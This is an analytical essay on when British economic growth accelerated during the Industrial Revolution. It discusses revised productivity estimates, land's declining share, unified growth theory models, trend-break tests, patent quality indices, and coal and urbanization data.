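Gregory Clark had earlier combined wages, rents and returns on capital into a productivity series, and found that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the difference to a mistake in Clark's calculation, since corrected, that created a false drop of more than a fifth between the 1540s and 1550s. The economic historian Robert Allen's estimates for farming also contradict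 Clark's result, showing productivity rising by 162 per cent between 1500 and 1850.

### Less dependence on land

The main version of the model includes capital, K:

output = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1 − α − β)

Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when its input grows by 1 per cent. Bouscasse and colleagues keep the exponents constant until 1760 and then let them vary, using Feinstein's figures for capital and Clark's for land rents.

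Rents are informative because the model implies that:

land rent / wage = α / (1 − α − β) × L / Z

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If land had remained as important in production, rents should have more than tripled relative to wages. Since rents rose only modestly, Bouscasse and colleagues infer that land's exponent, α, fell. They estimate that it dropped from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860, while capital's exponent rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and labour's from 0.23 to 0.36.

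This change accounts for much of the faster growth in output. When α is large, population growth lowers wages sharply. But wages rose after 1800, so a model with a fixed α needs productivity growth of 16 per cent a decade to explain the rise. If land matters less, the same population growth lowers wages less, and productivity growth of 5 per cent a decade is enough. The equations also imply a second effect on wages, which equal labour's exponent times output per worker. An increase in that exponent from 0.23 to 0.36 would raise wages by more than half even if output per worker stayed the same.

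When the exponents change, the growth of A depends on the units used for labour, so A no longer measures productivity reliably. Bouscasse and colleagues use a Malmquist index instead. For each pair of neighbouring decades, they calculate the ratio of the later economy's potential output to the earlier one's, given the same inputs. They do this with each decade's inputs and take the geometric mean of the two ratios.

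They attribute the decline in land's importance mainly to steam power. Horses needed pasture and firewood needed forests, but a steam engine could run on coal from underground. They cite the historian Tony Wrigley's estimates that coal provided 11 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and 92 per cent in 1850.

However, the same estimates put coal's share at 50 per cent in 1700, before Newcomen built his engine. Land may have been losing importance long before 1760, when the capital figures begin. If so, some of the growth before 1760 that Bouscasse and colleagues count as productivity came from land's declining importance. True productivity growth in the first phase would then be below 2 per cent a decade, and the rise to 5 per cent would be larger. Rents could also have stayed low for reasons unrelated to steam. Britain was importing more food, and the model has no foreign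 trade, so cheap foreign grain would look like a fall in the importance of English land.

The size of the land effect is less certain than its direction. In this kind of model the exponents are shares of income, so labour would have received only 23 per cent of national income in 1760. Crafts's growth accounting gives labour a weight of 60 per cent, though his formula leaves out land. Bouscasse and colleagues respond that land's exponent overstates its share of income if land and labour are hard to substitute for each other. With a plausible degree of substitution, an α of 0.70 in the simple model would correspond to a land share of 0.46. But they kept the simple model for the years after 1760, because a more general model is hard to estimate while the exponents are changing.

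### Why the second step shrank between versions

The table gives productivity growth in per cent a decade. In every version, growth before 1600 is zero.

| Version | Capital included | Land's importance after 1760 | Days worked per year | Second break | Growth from 1600 | Growth after second break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main | No | Constant | Vary | 1810 | 4 | 18 |
| 2021, with capital | Yes | Constant | Vary | 1810 | 3 | 14 |
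| November 2022 | Yes | Falls | Vary | 1760 | 3 | 4 |
| March 2023 | Yes | Falls | Vary | 1760 | 3 | 6 |
| 2025, simple | No | Constant | Constant | 1810 | 4 | 19 |
| 2025, with capital | Yes | Constant | Constant | 1810 | 3 | 16 |
| 2025, main | Yes | Falls | Constant | 1810 | 2 | 5 |
| 2025, days vary | Yes | Falls | Vary | 1810 | 3 | 6 |

In 2021, Bouscasse and colleagues concluded that the Industrial Revolution was revolutionary. They said their view was closer to Deane and Cole's than to Crafts and Harley's, and they rejected theories in which growth speeds up very gradually. They estimated that productivity was about 440 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500, but lowered this estimate to 130 per cent by 2023 and to 95 per cent in 2025.

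In the 2025 article, including capital lowers estimated productivity growth after 1810 from 19 to 16 per cent a decade, because some of the rise in wages came from investment. Letting land's importance fall accounts for most of the reduction, lowering the estimate from 16 to 5 per cent.

Another cause of the difference between the 2023 and 2025 results is the assumed length of the working year. The 2023 version used estimates by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, in which days worked per year rose far above their medieval level after the early seventeenth century. If people worked more days, the extra labour would have pushed wages down, so productivity must have grown faster to keep wages up. The main 2025 version assumes a constant working year, because historians disagree about how much it lengthened. When Bouscasse and colleagues put the longer working year back, they again get 3 and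 6 per cent.

The 4 per cent estimate comes from slides that Bouscasse and colleagues presented in 2022. Its 95 per cent range was 2 to 7 per cent, which includes the 6 per cent they published a few months later. Steinsson, one of the three economists, described the acceleration estimated in the slides as minimal.

All these versions use the same builders' wage series and very similar population figures. The second step shrank because the economists adopted better assumptions about how the economy worked. Few historians would accept that land was as important to production in the railway age as in 1300. The evidence that growth began around 1600 is much stronger, because the result holds in every version and with other wage and population series.

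Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the shift away from land can be counted either as productivity growth or as structural change, depending on how detailed the model is, so the smaller rise does not mean that the economy hardly sped up. The simple version's rise from 4 to 19 per cent a decade is the better measure of how much England improved at supporting a growing population. The rise from 2 to 5 per cent better shows how much of that improvement came from producing more with given inputs, apart from investment, although some of the benefit of using less land is counted separately.

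### Engels' pause

Real wages in Britain barely rose during the early decades of industrialization, even though productivity was growing. Economists call this "Engels' pause", after Engels, who argued that capitalists were taking the gains. In Clark's series, wages in 1800 were slightly lower than in 1730.

Bouscasse and colleagues explain the pause mainly by population growth. In their full model, if the return on capital is steady, wages stay constant when the population growth rate equals productivity growth divided by α. With productivity growing by 2 per cent a decade and an α of 0.54, that rate is 3.7 per cent. Britain's population was growing by about 10 per cent a decade at the end of the eighteenth century, so there would have been downward pressure on wages even if capitalists had not taken a larger share of income.

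Allen reached a similar conclusion by a different method. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, he found that wages would not have stagnated without population growth, but that slow investment and the difficulty of replacing workers with capital also held wages back. Engels's explanation and the one based on population growth can therefore both be partly right. Bouscasse and colleagues cannot test Engels's claim before 1760, because their model holds labour's share constant until then. For 1760–1860, they estimate that labour and capital both gained at the expense of land.

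Their explanation covers a different period from much of the earlier debate, which Bouscasse and colleagues note was usually about the first half of the nineteenth century. Clark's wage series rises strongly from about 1810, while Feinstein's and Allen's stay flat for a few decades longer. If Feinstein's and Allen's series are right, population growth has to explain why wages stayed flat even after productivity growth had sped up. Using Allen's wages from 1770 onwards makes little difference to the productivity estimates.

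### How fast could population grow without lowering incomes?

Flat wages can hide a large change in what an economy is able to sustain. Tepper and Borowiecki (2015), in *Accounting for breakout in Britain*, measure this ability as the fastest rate at which population can grow without reducing income per person. In its simplest form, it is:

maximum sustainable population growth = productivity growth / land's share of output

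The full formula adds terms for extra capital per person and for newly usable land. The measure can rise because methods improve faster or because production depends less on land.

In their model, population growth rises with income up to a peak and then declines, because richer families eventually choose to have fewer children. While the sustainable rate is below this peak, population growth can absorb all the gains from better methods. Once the sustainable rate passes the peak, the population no longer grows fast enough to absorb the gains, and income per person keeps rising.

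Tepper and Borowiecki find that the rate of population growth Britain could sustain was still at a Malthusian level in the late seventeenth century, but by the early nineteenth century was higher than any rate of population growth ever recorded. This was well before incomes began to grow at modern rates, which happened after 1830 in Broadberry and van Leeuwen's figures. Tepper and Borowiecki argue that Crafts and Harley could therefore be right about slow growth even though the economy had changed dramatically.

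The estimates by Bouscasse and colleagues imply a similar pattern. Dividing 2 per cent by 0.54 gives a sustainable rate of 3.7 per cent a decade before 1800, and dividing 5 per cent by 0.29 gives about 17 per cent by 1860. The sustainable rate more than quadruples, while productivity growth rises only two and a half times. The patterns agree partly because both calculations divide productivity growth by a measure of land's importance.

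The two studies disagree about coal. Tepper and Borowiecki attribute most of the increase to better technology and the move away from farming, and find that coal, capital and trade contributed little. Bouscasse and colleagues regard coal-fired steam as the main reason that land became less important, but they infer land's declining importance from rents and capital. Their model does not include coal, so their estimates cannot separate the effect of steam from that of the shift out of farming.

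Tepper and Borowiecki call the change rapid, but it took more than a century. Their estimate of the starting rate may also be too low. For the years before 1700, they used Allen's estimates for farming and assumed no productivity growth in the rest of the economy. If productivity was also growing in the industries that men moved into during the seventeenth century, the sustainable rate was higher by 1700 than they estimate, and it rose less steeply afterwards.

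## Growth theory's intermediate stage between stagnation and modern growth

If an economy becomes able to support many more people before it makes them richer, total output should speed up first and average income later. Unified growth theory is the main attempt to explain this order. In its models, a Malthusian economy becomes a modern one without an outside shock. Galor and Weil built the standard model in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997) and published a revised version in 2000.

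Earlier economists saw the change as a jump between two equilibria, states in which an economy tends to stay. Le Fur (2025), in *Inside the black box of population growth*, describes how Robert Solow, Richard Nelson and Harvey Leibenstein showed in the 1950s that population growth could hold a poor country in a trap, from which a large burst of investment might lift it. That fits Rostow's short take-off but not the evidence for gradual growth, which is why Galor (2005), in *Unified Growth Theory*, rejected a single shock as the explanation. But small disturbances die out in a stable equilibrium, so an economy should not be able to leave one gradually. Galor and Weil had solved this problem with a model in which the equilibrium itself can disappear.

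### Three regimes

Galor divides history into three regimes. The table gives his dates for today's rich regions, mainly Western Europe, as Nielsen (2016) reports them in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Absence of Takeoffs*.

| Regime | Dates | Income per person | Population | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Until 1750 | No lasting growth | Grows slowly, and faster when incomes rise | Very little |
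| Post-Malthusian | 1750–1850 | Grows slowly | Grows much faster as incomes rise | Begins to spread |
| Sustained growth | From about 1850 | Grows quickly | Growth slows as incomes rise | Rises sharply |

The boundary at 1750 is blurred. In the figures that Galor and Weil use, Western Europe's total output grew by 0.3 per cent a year in 1500–1700 and 0.6 per cent a year in 1700–1820. Population growth accounted for two-thirds of output growth in both periods, so income per person was already rising slowly before 1700.

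### How parents choose

In the model, technical progress depends on the number of people, L, and their average schooling, e:

g = G(e, L)

Here g is the percentage by which technology improves in a generation. A larger population produces more ideas and provides a larger market for them, and educated people are more likely to improve on existing methods.

Parents decide how much schooling to give their children by looking at how fast technology is changing. Galor and Weil took this idea from the economist Theodore Schultz. When farming methods stay the same, children can learn all they need by watching their parents. When methods change quickly, what the parents know goes out of date, and it becomes worth paying for an education that helps children judge new methods. Below some rate of progress, ĝ, parents provide no schooling at all:

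e = 0 if g ≤ ĝ, and e rises with g if g > ĝ

Schooling competes with family size because both take up parents' time. If T is the share of time parents spend on their children, q the share that each child needs and s the extra share for each year of schooling, the number of children is:

n = T / (q + s × e)

Each child has one parent in the model, so the population is constant when n, the number of children per parent, is 1. Poor parents must first earn enough to survive. If they need an income of m and could earn z by working all the time, they have a fraction 1 − m/z of their time left for children. Richer parents spend a fixed share of their time, b, on children, however much they earn.

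Suppose parents need an income of 80 to subsist (m), each child takes 20 per cent of their time, and they spend at most 30 per cent of their time on children (b). At a potential income of 100, they have a fifth of their time left after earning 80, so they raise one child. If potential income rises to about 114, they reach the 30 per cent limit and raise 1.5 children. If a little schooling then raises the time each child takes to 22 per cent, they still raise 1.36 children. If more schooling raises it to 30 per cent, they raise only one child, and further increases in income no longer lead to larger families.

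Better technology therefore has two opposite effects on population. It lets poor parents afford more children, but it also gives all parents a reason to have fewer and educate them better. Galor and Weil argue that population boomed in the post-Malthusian regime because the first effect was larger at that stage, and that births later fell because the second overtook it.

The last part of the model is Malthusian. Output per worker depends on human capital and on x, which is technology multiplied by land and divided by the number of workers. From one generation to the next:

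new x = old x × (1 + g) / n

If technology and population both grow by 10 per cent, x does not change and nobody becomes richer.

### How the Malthusian equilibrium disappears

While technical progress is slower than ĝ, average income barely rises. In the example above, population is constant when average income is 100 and grows by 10 per cent a generation when it is just under 103, so technical progress could speed up from zero to 10 per cent a generation while average income rose by less than 3 per cent. But population is growing, and each increase makes progress slightly faster. Galor calls variables of this kind latent because they change for a long time without much effect on income.

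A simplified version of the model, with straight lines instead of curves, shows what happens next. In this version, progress in per cent per generation equals the population in millions plus three times the average years of schooling. Parents provide half a year of schooling for each percentage point of progress above 10 per cent, up to a maximum of six years.

With 3 million people, the only stable outcome is no schooling and progress of 3 per cent. With 8 million, no schooling is still stable, but so is six years of schooling with progress of 26 per cent. A big enough shock could move the economy from the first to the second. Galor and Weil mention this possibility but do not pursue it, because in their account population keeps growing until no shock is needed. Above 10 million, the equilibrium without schooling no longer exists. Progress exceeds 10 per cent even if nobody goes to school,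 so parents begin to provide schooling, which speeds up progress and leads them to provide more.

The transition can still be slow. If the population stays at 10.2 million, schooling rises to 0.1 years in the first generation and 0.25 in the second, and takes nine generations to reach six years. About two-thirds of the increase comes in the last three generations. At 12 million, the same rise takes four generations. The new growth process begins at a definite point, but an observer looking for a jump within 25 years might not find one near it.

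Galor's later survey, *Unified Growth Theory* (2025), compares the change to a kettle that heats up without visible effect until the water boils. Galor calls the rise in living standards sudden but accepts Crafts and Harley's evidence that productivity grew gradually. He can hold both views because he is comparing the past two centuries with 300,000 years of human existence. The kettle illustrates the threshold well, but it suggests a speed that the equations do not imply.

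Galor describes a second hidden variable, from work with Omer Moav. Parents inclined to invest in each child may have had more surviving descendants, which would have slowly spread this inclination. Records of nearly half a million descendants of settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800 offer some support, because founders with moderately large families had more descendants after four generations than those with the largest families. But this does not show that parents passed the inclination to their children, or that it spread widely enough to affect technology.

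### Two dates for one transition

The post-Malthusian regime matters for the argument about timing because population growth absorbs much of the early gain in output. The growth rates below are hypothetical and are given in per cent a year.

| Period | Total output | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1750 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 1750–1800 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1800–1850 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
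| After 1850 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the transition is dated to when growth reaches half its modern rate, it falls in 1750 for total output and in 1850 for income per person. Between those dates, output multiplies by about 3.6, while income per person rises by only about 40 per cent. The largest jump in the growth of income per person, a full percentage point, comes in 1850, mostly because population growth slows rather than because output grows faster.

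Western Europe followed the same broad pattern. According to Galor and Weil, population growth equalled two-thirds of output growth before 1820, 40 per cent in 1820–70 and 20 per cent in 1929–90. In Britain too, total output began growing faster well before 1800, but income per person did not grow quickly until after 1830.

However, the British sequence does not quite match the theory. Births in England and Wales did not peak until 1871, so smaller families cannot explain the faster income growth after 1830, or a regime of sustained growth that began around 1850, though they can help explain why growth continued. France is harder to explain because its birth rate began to fall in the mid-eighteenth century, long before industry could have created much demand for schooling. Galor accepts the usual explanation that the cause was cultural, and attributes only the steep fall after 1870 to technology.

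### A technology that waits until it pays

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, reach a similar change of regime without schooling or any choice about family size. In their model, people can make the same good in two ways. Family farms use capital (K), labour (N) and land (Z), while factories use only capital and labour:

farm output = A × K^0.1 × N^0.6 × Z^0.3

factory output = B × K^0.4 × N^0.6

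A and B are the productivity of the two methods, and each grows at its own constant rate. Both methods are available from the beginning, but nobody builds a factory until it would make a profit at current wages (w) and the current cost of renting capital (r). That requires:

B > (r / 0.4)^0.4 × (w / 0.6)^0.6

In a Malthusian economy, wages and the return on capital have no long-run trend, so the right-hand side stays constant. B keeps growing, so it must eventually pass this threshold. If B starts at a tenth of the required level and doubles every century, no factory opens for about 330 years. Producers then begin to move capital and labour into a method that does not need land, and population growth holds down incomes much less than before.

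The transition involves no burst of invention, since productivity in each method grows at the same rate before and after. It also takes time in Hansen and Prescott's simulation, where three generations of 35 years pass before farms use less than 1 per cent of capital and labour.

Tepper and Borowiecki measure sustainable population growth as productivity growth divided by land's share of output, which helps to compare the two models. In Galor and Weil's model, land's share is constant, so the economy escapes stagnation only because technology improves faster and parents choose smaller families. In Hansen and Prescott's, land's share also falls. Hansen and Prescott's model better fits Bouscasse and colleagues' finding that land became less important after 1760. But Hansen and Prescott do not explain why productivity grows, and they admit that their theory does not explain why population growth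 eventually slows, which they model by fitting a curve to historical data.

### Was schooling important early enough?

British output growth had already more than doubled during the eighteenth century, yet people born in England and Wales in 1801–05 received only 2.3 years of schooling on average. The average later rose to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born in 1897–1906. Schooling may have risen somewhat before 1800, but an average of only 2.3 years makes it unlikely that schooling drove the first acceleration in growth.

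Galor places industry's main demand for education in the second phase of industrialization, which fits these figures better. This timing also weakens the link between the formal model and the Industrial Revolution, because in the model the Malthusian equilibrium disappears only when parents begin to pay for schooling. If that happened in the mid-nineteenth century, the model needs something else to explain why output grew faster in the eighteenth, and a larger population is the obvious candidate.

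Galor and Weil also concede that parts of the Industrial Revolution reduced the need for skill in the long run. They argue that any new technology rewards education while people are still learning to use it, and cite research on India's green revolution, in which new farming methods raised both the return to schooling and enrolment. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that it operated in Lancashire in 1780. Galor lists more direct evidence from studies in England, France and Germany, which found that new technology and skills went together early in industrialization. However, the theory requires that parents had fewer children in order to give each one these skills, so skills that a mechanic learned on the job would not count.

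The other trigger, population size, also fits England poorly. The country had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300, but Bouscasse and colleagues find productivity growing only from about 1600. If ideas crossed borders, the relevant population may have been Europe's or the world's. Galor's figures show world population growing from 295 million around the year 1000 to nearly half a billion in 1500. Using a larger population makes the theory more plausible as an account of when modern growth began somewhere, but the theory then no longer explains why growth began in England. Galor explains that by differences in institutions, culture and geography.

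### Dates put in by hand

Neither original model predicts when the Industrial Revolution should have happened. Galor and Weil do not estimate the rate of progress at which schooling becomes worthwhile, so the only evidence that an economy has crossed that threshold is that its growth has changed.

Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, tried to explain the date by running the Hansen-Prescott model on English data for 1245–1845. They used Clark's estimates for the productivity of the land-using method. They had no such estimates for the other method, so they chose productivity figures that first made it profitable in 1745. They then had its productivity grow by 10 per cent every 25 years, a rate they picked so that population growth would not start to fall before 1870.

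Hansen and colleagues conclude that the transition could not realistically have come much earlier. In support, they show that the date stays the same even if the productivity of the land-using method does not decline after the fifteenth century, as it does in Clark's figures. With higher productivity, population grows until wages return to their old level, and factories still become profitable in 1745. This result is useful because Bouscasse and colleagues dispute Clark's figures. But it also means that the date depends almost entirely on the series for factory productivity, which Hansen and colleagues made up because nobody can measure how productive factories would have been before anyone built them.

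The model can still be tested on what it does not take as given. It reproduces the ups and downs of income per person quite well when plague shocks are added. It does worse on population, which grew faster than in the simulation, especially after 1750, so it misses much of the population boom that defines the post-Malthusian regime. It also puts 12 per cent of labour and 31 per cent of capital into the new method as early as 1745. That is too much if the new method means factories, since Arkwright patented the water frame only in 1769, and too little if it means any work that needs little land, because more than two in five men already worked in manufacturing or construction.

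### Nielsen's claim that nothing took off

Growth theorists borrowed Rostow's word "take-off" for the escape from stagnation, but they did not limit it to two or three decades as he did. Nielsen argues that no such escape occurred. He fits curves to Angus Maddison's estimates of total output and finds that growth in Western Europe was hyperbolic and did not change course around 1750. He also finds no take-off in poorer regions around 1900. In his view, hyperbolic growth looks like stagnation followed by a leap only because it is slow for so long.

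He is right that a steep curve is not evidence of a break, and that phrases such as "sudden spurt", which Galor has used, encourage this mistake. But total output is the wrong series for testing a theory about stagnant incomes. In a Malthusian economy output grows whenever population does, and in Galor and Weil's model its growth accelerates because a larger population improves technology faster. Total output can also hide a change of regime. If it grows at a constant 2 per cent a year while population growth falls from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent, growth in income per person triples from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

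Nielsen reports a similar result for world income per person. A world average is also a weak test. By Galor's dates, rich and poor regions left the Malthusian regime about 150 years apart, so averaging them would smooth out both changes.

His method also makes late changes hard to see. He recommends working with the reciprocal of output because this turns a hyperbola into a straight line. If output is 100 in an early year, a 5 per cent error changes the reciprocal by about 0.0005. If output is 1,000 in a later year, it has to double to change the reciprocal by the same amount. Maddison's estimates have large gaps before 1500, so few early points constrain the curve.

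Nielsen does find accelerations in Africa around 1820 and in Asia around 1950, but he does not count them as takeoffs because output was already growing. By that standard, an economy with a growing population could almost never take off. Galor argues that the link between population and income changed, and testing this requires separate data series for population and income.

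## Which measures show a break

Annual British series show turns that Nielsen's long curves do not, but the dates differ from one series to another. Patents began to multiply after 1750 and industrial output began growing faster around 1780, while income per person did not grow quickly until the 1820s. Other measures, such as coal's share of energy, rose for centuries without an obvious turn.

### How a trend-break test works

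A series that grows at a steady rate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a change in its growth rate is a kink. If historians suspect a break at a particular date before looking at the data, they can fit one line before that date and another after it, then check whether the slopes differ by more than chance would explain. If they use the data to pick the date, this check finds breaks too often, because even random fluctuations will look like a kink somewhere.

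*Localized or Generalized Growth?* (Pereira 2010) uses a test by the econometrician Timothy Vogelsang that accounts for searching many years for a break. The test fits the trend with and without a break at every possible year and calculates how much the break improves the fit. The year with the largest improvement counts as a break only if that improvement passes a high threshold. In the version Pereira used most often, the threshold at the 5 per cent level is 31.3, compared with 7.8 for an ordinary test of a date fixed in advance.

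The test finds only one break at a time, so Pereira ran it separately on 1750–1800 and 1800–1850. In the earlier period, 13 of the 15 industries he lists had a break, and 11 of those 13 grew faster afterwards. Growth in cotton yarn rose from 3.1 to 7.9 per cent a year in 1781, and growth in iron from 1.7 to 8.1 per cent in 1790. Growth also rose in linens, from 1.2 to 2.4 per cent in 1781, and in woollen cloth, from 0.6 to 1.6 per cent in 1773. Pereira concluded that faster growth was not confined to cotton and iron.

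Some of these breaks mean little. Paper's growth rate rose only from 1.4 to 1.7 per cent. Sugar's break came in 1797, so its later growth rate of 8.4 per cent covers only about three years. The test estimates up to 14 coefficients from some 50 years of data, and significance thresholds worked out for long series may be too low for such short ones. The breaks in exports in 1781 and imports in 1784 came around the end of the American War of Independence, so part of the later growth in trade was probably recovery from the war. Pereira raises the same possibility for the years after the Napoleonic Wars. The breaks in linens and woollens are still reasonable evidence that the acceleration reached older industries.

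### Fixed trends and drifting trends

Whether a kink is significant depends on how fully output recovers after a bad year. Suppose output normally grows by 1 per cent a year from a level of 100, and a failed harvest cuts it by 10 per cent. If output has a fixed trend, it grows faster than usual for a few years until it is back on its old path, and it reaches about 122 after twenty years. If the trend drifts, output resumes normal growth from the lower level and reaches only about 110. Statisticians call the first kind of series trend-stationary and the second difference-stationary.

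A series that drifts at random can rise for decades by chance, which looks like faster growth. A lasting departure from trend is therefore much stronger evidence of a break if output normally returns to a fixed trend. The usual way to distinguish the two cases is a Dickey-Fuller test, which checks whether output tends to grow faster after falling below its trend.

David Greasley and Les Oxley used this distinction in 1994 to define the Industrial Revolution. They argued that it would count as a separate economic epoch if shocks to output had permanent effects during it but only temporary ones before and after. They found this pattern in industrial output, where shocks had permanent effects between 1780 and 1851.

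Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, reject this definition, as they had in 1994. They think an industrial revolution is a large rise in trend growth, whatever happens to shocks. They also think Greasley and Oxley should have compared a drifting trend with a fixed curve instead of a fixed straight line, because growth in industrial output rose and later fell. Crafts and Mills's own test cannot rule out drift in 1782–1851 when the fixed trend is straight, but it strongly rejects drift when they fit a curved trend to 1782–1913.

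This does not fully answer Greasley and Oxley. A flexible curve can follow a wandering series closely, which makes the remaining fluctuations look temporary. However, seventy years is a short period for a Dickey-Fuller test, and a failure to rule out drift is weak evidence that shocks were permanent. Crafts and Mills show that the result also depends on whether the trend is allowed to break. British GDP per person after 1663 appears to drift when they fit one straight trend, but they can reject drift in every segment once they add breaks in 1707 and 1822.

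In 1989, Crafts, Leybourne and Mills modelled industrial output with a growth rate that can drift a little each year. This model suits a gradual acceleration, but it shows how the growth rate changed over time instead of giving the date of a break.

### Six centuries of GDP

In 2017, Crafts and Mills used the annual estimates by Broadberry and his co-authors, extended to 1913. They found that trend growth in GDP per person was 0.03 per cent a year until 1663, 0.84 per cent until 1707, 0.27 per cent until 1822 and 1.03 per cent afterwards. Growth in total GDP and industrial output sped up in 1781, before the 1822 rise for GDP per person. Total GDP growth rose from 0.60 to 2.04 per cent a year, and industrial growth from 0.67 to 2.66 per cent.

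Crafts and Mills chose these dates by eye, guided by Broadberry's account, and then checked that nearby years did not fit better, so their work is better evidence about how much growth changed than about exactly when. Greasley, Madsen and Wohar allowed two breaks in the same estimates, extended to 2011, and placed the breaks in 1582 and 1853.

Fitting a straight line on each side of 1781 also makes the change look sharper than it was. Crafts and Mills prefer a curve for the later period. Its coefficients imply that total GDP growth jumped from about 0.6 to 1.3 per cent a year in 1781, then climbed to a peak of 2.3 per cent in 1857. Industrial growth jumped from about 0.7 to 1.9 per cent and reached 3.0 per cent in 1842. The jumps may be partly artificial, since the model allows a sudden change in 1781 and would attribute to that year an acceleration spread over the surrounding decades.

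### What annual data can detect

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to find a break in income per person. Suppose growth each year is a constant average plus a random shock with standard deviation s, and the average changes by d percentage points in a known year. With N years of data on each side, each average has a standard error of s/√N, and the difference between them has a standard error of s√(2/N). For d to equal two standard errors:

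N = 8s² / d²

The table applies this to changes close to those that Crafts and Mills report, and gives the number of years needed on each side of the break.

| Change in growth | Years needed if s = 4 | Years needed if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points, as in income per person | 261 | 65 |
| 1.4 points, as in total output | 65 | 16 |
| 2.0 points, as in industrial output | 32 | 8 |

The formula assumes that the data contain no errors, that shocks are independent from year to year and equally large before and after the break, and that growth changes abruptly and then stays constant. Even if all this holds, a test with N years on each side would detect the change only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly twice as many years.

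Independent growth shocks also imply a drifting trend, because nothing makes up for a bad year. If output returns to a fixed trend, historians can measure growth from the slope of a fitted line, which becomes precise much faster:

N³ = 96s² / d²

Here s is the scatter of output around its trend. With s at 4 and d at 0.7, about 15 years on each side of the break are enough if each year's deviation from trend is independent of the last. If the deviations are as large and persistent as those in Crafts and Mills's model of GDP per person, roughly 40 years are needed on each side.

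The choice between a fixed and a drifting trend can matter more than data quality. Crafts and Mills estimated growth in GDP per person after 1822 at between 0.97 and 1.09 per cent, but this narrow range depends on their assumption of fixed trends. When they smoothed the series without that assumption, the standard errors were about 0.8 percentage points and no difference in growth between periods was statistically significant. They consider that result too pessimistic, which is reasonable because it would cast doubt on whether even the Victorian economy grew.

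### Patents

Patents show the earliest sharp turn. Economics Observatory reports an average of about seven patents a year until the 1750s and 500 a year by the 1840s, which implies growth of nearly 5 per cent a year. Sullivan (1989), in *England's Age of invention*, identified a trend break in the series. Nuvolari and Tartari (2011), in *Bennet Woodcroft and the value of English patents, 1617–1841*, place the break around 1760, while Pereira gives Sullivan's date as 1754. The increase covered many industries. Sullivan (1990), in *The Revolution of Ideas*, found so much patenting outside the industries known for new technology that he doubted there was a leading sector.

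The number of patents could have risen because people invented more or because they patented more of what they invented. Officials registered patents without checking that the inventions worked, and some medicine sellers took out patents as advertising. Christine MacLeod and her colleagues found that 18 per cent of the 2,010 nineteenth-century steam-engine patents they examined were for perpetual-motion machines or other impossible devices, even though the fee was more than an average household earned in a year. Sullivan thought this fee would have discouraged worthless applications. Many real inventions, including the spinning mule, were never patented.

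#### Weighting patents by quality

Nuvolari and Tartari used an index from the 1850s, compiled by the patent official Bennet Woodcroft, that lists where technical and legal publications had discussed each patent. Watt's 1769 patent has 20 references, while a minor improvement to Newcomen's engine has two. Because later patents had more journals to appear in, Nuvolari and Tartari divided each patent's number of references by the average for its period. The top 0.5 per cent of patents by this measure reached half their 1617–1841 total by 1794, while patents as a whole did not reach half of theirs until 1823.

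Woodcroft's index has some odd results. John Kay's flying shuttle, which greatly sped up weaving, has one reference, while an impractical steamboat by Jonathan Hulls has nine. *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) therefore adds two measures for the 13,070 patents of 1700–1850: how many of ten modern reference books mention the invention, and how many of nine biographical sources include its inventor. The paper adjusts all three measures for the patent's decade and industry, then uses a statistical model to estimate the quality score that best accounts for what they have in common.

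They treated the top 0.5 per cent, about 65 patents, as "macroinventions", Mokyr's term for radically new ideas without a clear precedent. More than half of these were patented by 1800, compared with 16 per cent of the rest, the "microinventions". The sharp rise in patent numbers therefore consisted mostly of smaller improvements and came after many of the famous machines.

The macroinventions show no sharp break. Nuvolari and colleagues found that they did not cluster more than random events would, although their rate changed over time. One of the better-fitting equations implies a large but smooth increase, from about one macroinvention every forty years in 1700 to one every three or four years in 1750 and three every four years around 1800.

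With only 65 events in 150 years, however, a test could easily miss some bunching. Modern reference books may also favour the inventions that historians already associate with the Industrial Revolution, which would bias the dates towards the traditional ones. Woodcroft's index avoids this problem and gives a similar result, so the early timing of the best patents is fairly secure.

### Coal and towns

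The break in coal output came much later than the break in patents. Pereira found no break between 1750 and 1800, but found that coal output's growth rate rose from 2.2 to 4.0 per cent a year in 1836, when railways and ironworks were expanding.

The shift from other fuels to coal was steadier. Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales imply that coal provided about an eighth as much energy as all other sources combined in 1560, the same amount by 1700, and more than eleven times as much by 1850. The ratio of coal to other sources grew by about 1.5 per cent a year before 1700 and 1.6 per cent afterwards. Estimates for three dates cannot rule out a shorter burst of growth between them, but they give no sign that the shift to coal began, or sped up much, with the steam engine.

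Towns also grew long before the factories. London was Europe's largest city by 1700. Wrigley estimated that about 8 per cent of England's people lived in towns of at least 5,000 in 1600, 17 per cent in 1700, 21 per cent in 1750 and 27.5 per cent in 1801. The share rose by about 9 percentage points in the seventeenth century and 10 in the eighteenth, so these estimates give little evidence of a break before 1800. Urbanization then accelerated. The 1851 census classed about half the population of England and Wales as urban, though it defined towns differently.

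### A starting date inferred from modern farms

*On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, dates the start of modern growth without using historical data on output. It arrives at 1812 for the United Kingdom and 1875 for the United States.

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's model resembles Hansen and Prescott's, with one method of production that needs land and another that does not. Once the second method becomes worthwhile, the share of workers using the first falls by a constant percentage each year. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke treat farming as the first method. They measure how fast its share of employment fell between 1949 and 2016, then extend that trend back to the year when the share would have been 100 per cent. In the United Kingdom, the share fell by about 2.1 per cent a year.

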